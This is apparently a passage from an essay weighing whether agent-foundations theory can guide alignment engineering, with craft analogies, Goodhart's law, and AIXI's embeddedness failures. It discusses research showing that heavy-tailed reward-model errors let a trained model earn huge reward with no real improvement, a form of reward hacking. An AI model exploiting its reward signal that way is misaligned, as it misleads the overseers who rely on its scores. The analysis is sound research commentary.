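A researcher who wants to apply a theorem about idealized agents to a neural network faces a harder problem of the same kind. She has to decide what counts as the agent, whether it has anything like a goal, and which of the theorem's assumptions are close enough to true. She can practise on today's models, where she can test her predictions, but not in the situation Yudkowsky and Soares worry about most, in which the first serious mistake is fatal. Learning to use a theory takes feedback, just as learning a hands-on skill does, so the loss of feedback threatens both.

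### Knowing which variables matter

A theory can still be very useful to people who have the skill or are learning it. Smiths who knew about vanadium still had to learn to forge wootz, but they could tell which ingots were worth forging. The Fogbank team could control the impurity once they knew about it. Once physicists understood inductance, they could tell a laser builder how short the leads had to be. In each case the learner still needed practice but could waste less of it.

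This is a good reply to the complaint that theory can't replace craft, and it supports a modest version of step 4. A theory could carry part of the know-how and reduce how much newcomers have to learn from one another or by trial and error.

However, researchers found all three of these variables by studying the device or material itself, often after years of failures. Agent-foundations researchers hope to identify the important variables before anyone builds the system. The F-1's engineers came closer to this when they learned from the Princeton theory what kind of change to make to the injector, but they still needed thousands of tests.

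### Two results from agent foundations

Work on Goodhart's law gives alignment engineers something they can use now. The law is that a measure becomes a worse guide once people select for it, and *Embedded Agency* discusses several ways in which this happens. In the simplest, a measured score is the true value plus an independent random error. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, then

expected true value = score × V / (V + E)

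where V is the variance of the true value and E the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, a method that scores 3 points above average is really only 1.5 points better, on average. An engineer who picks the best of 150 attempts should therefore expect it to do worse on a fresh test.

Thomas Kwa and colleagues concluded in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the outcome of preference training can depend on how often the reward model makes very large errors. If such errors are rare enough, and the errors are independent of true quality, training can still improve a model. If the errors are "heavy-tailed", meaning that huge ones are not so rare, a model can earn an enormous reward while being no better than when it started, even with RLHF's penalty for moving too far from the starting model. An engineer should therefore look at a reward model's largest errors as well as its average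 accuracy. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors. A stranger can learn from the paper that the frequency of very large errors matters, and try to measure it.

Work on AIXI is a much worse guide to practice. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers every program that could be producing its observations, and gives a program of L bits a weight of

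2⁻ᴸ

so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. No computer can run AIXI, because no procedure can work out what all those programs will do. AIXI also treats itself as separate from its environment, so it may fail to understand that an anvil dropped on its own hardware would destroy it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out to state such failures exactly and prove that they occur. They concentrated on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations. The work is useful within the theory, but an engineer would struggle to use it to change a training run, because AIXI's weights over all possible programs don't correspond to anything she can measure in a neural network. It also indicates how young the theory is, since researchers were still working out exactly what goes wrong with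 an ideal agent six years after *Embedded Agency*.

Working out a cannonball's orbit would not have helped a pilot until somebody built a rocket, but Newton could check his theory against the motion of the Moon long before then. Researchers on embedded agency have no comparable check yet, which weakens any defense that their work could also become useful later. Yudkowsky and Soares came to regard their own past alignment research as a failure.
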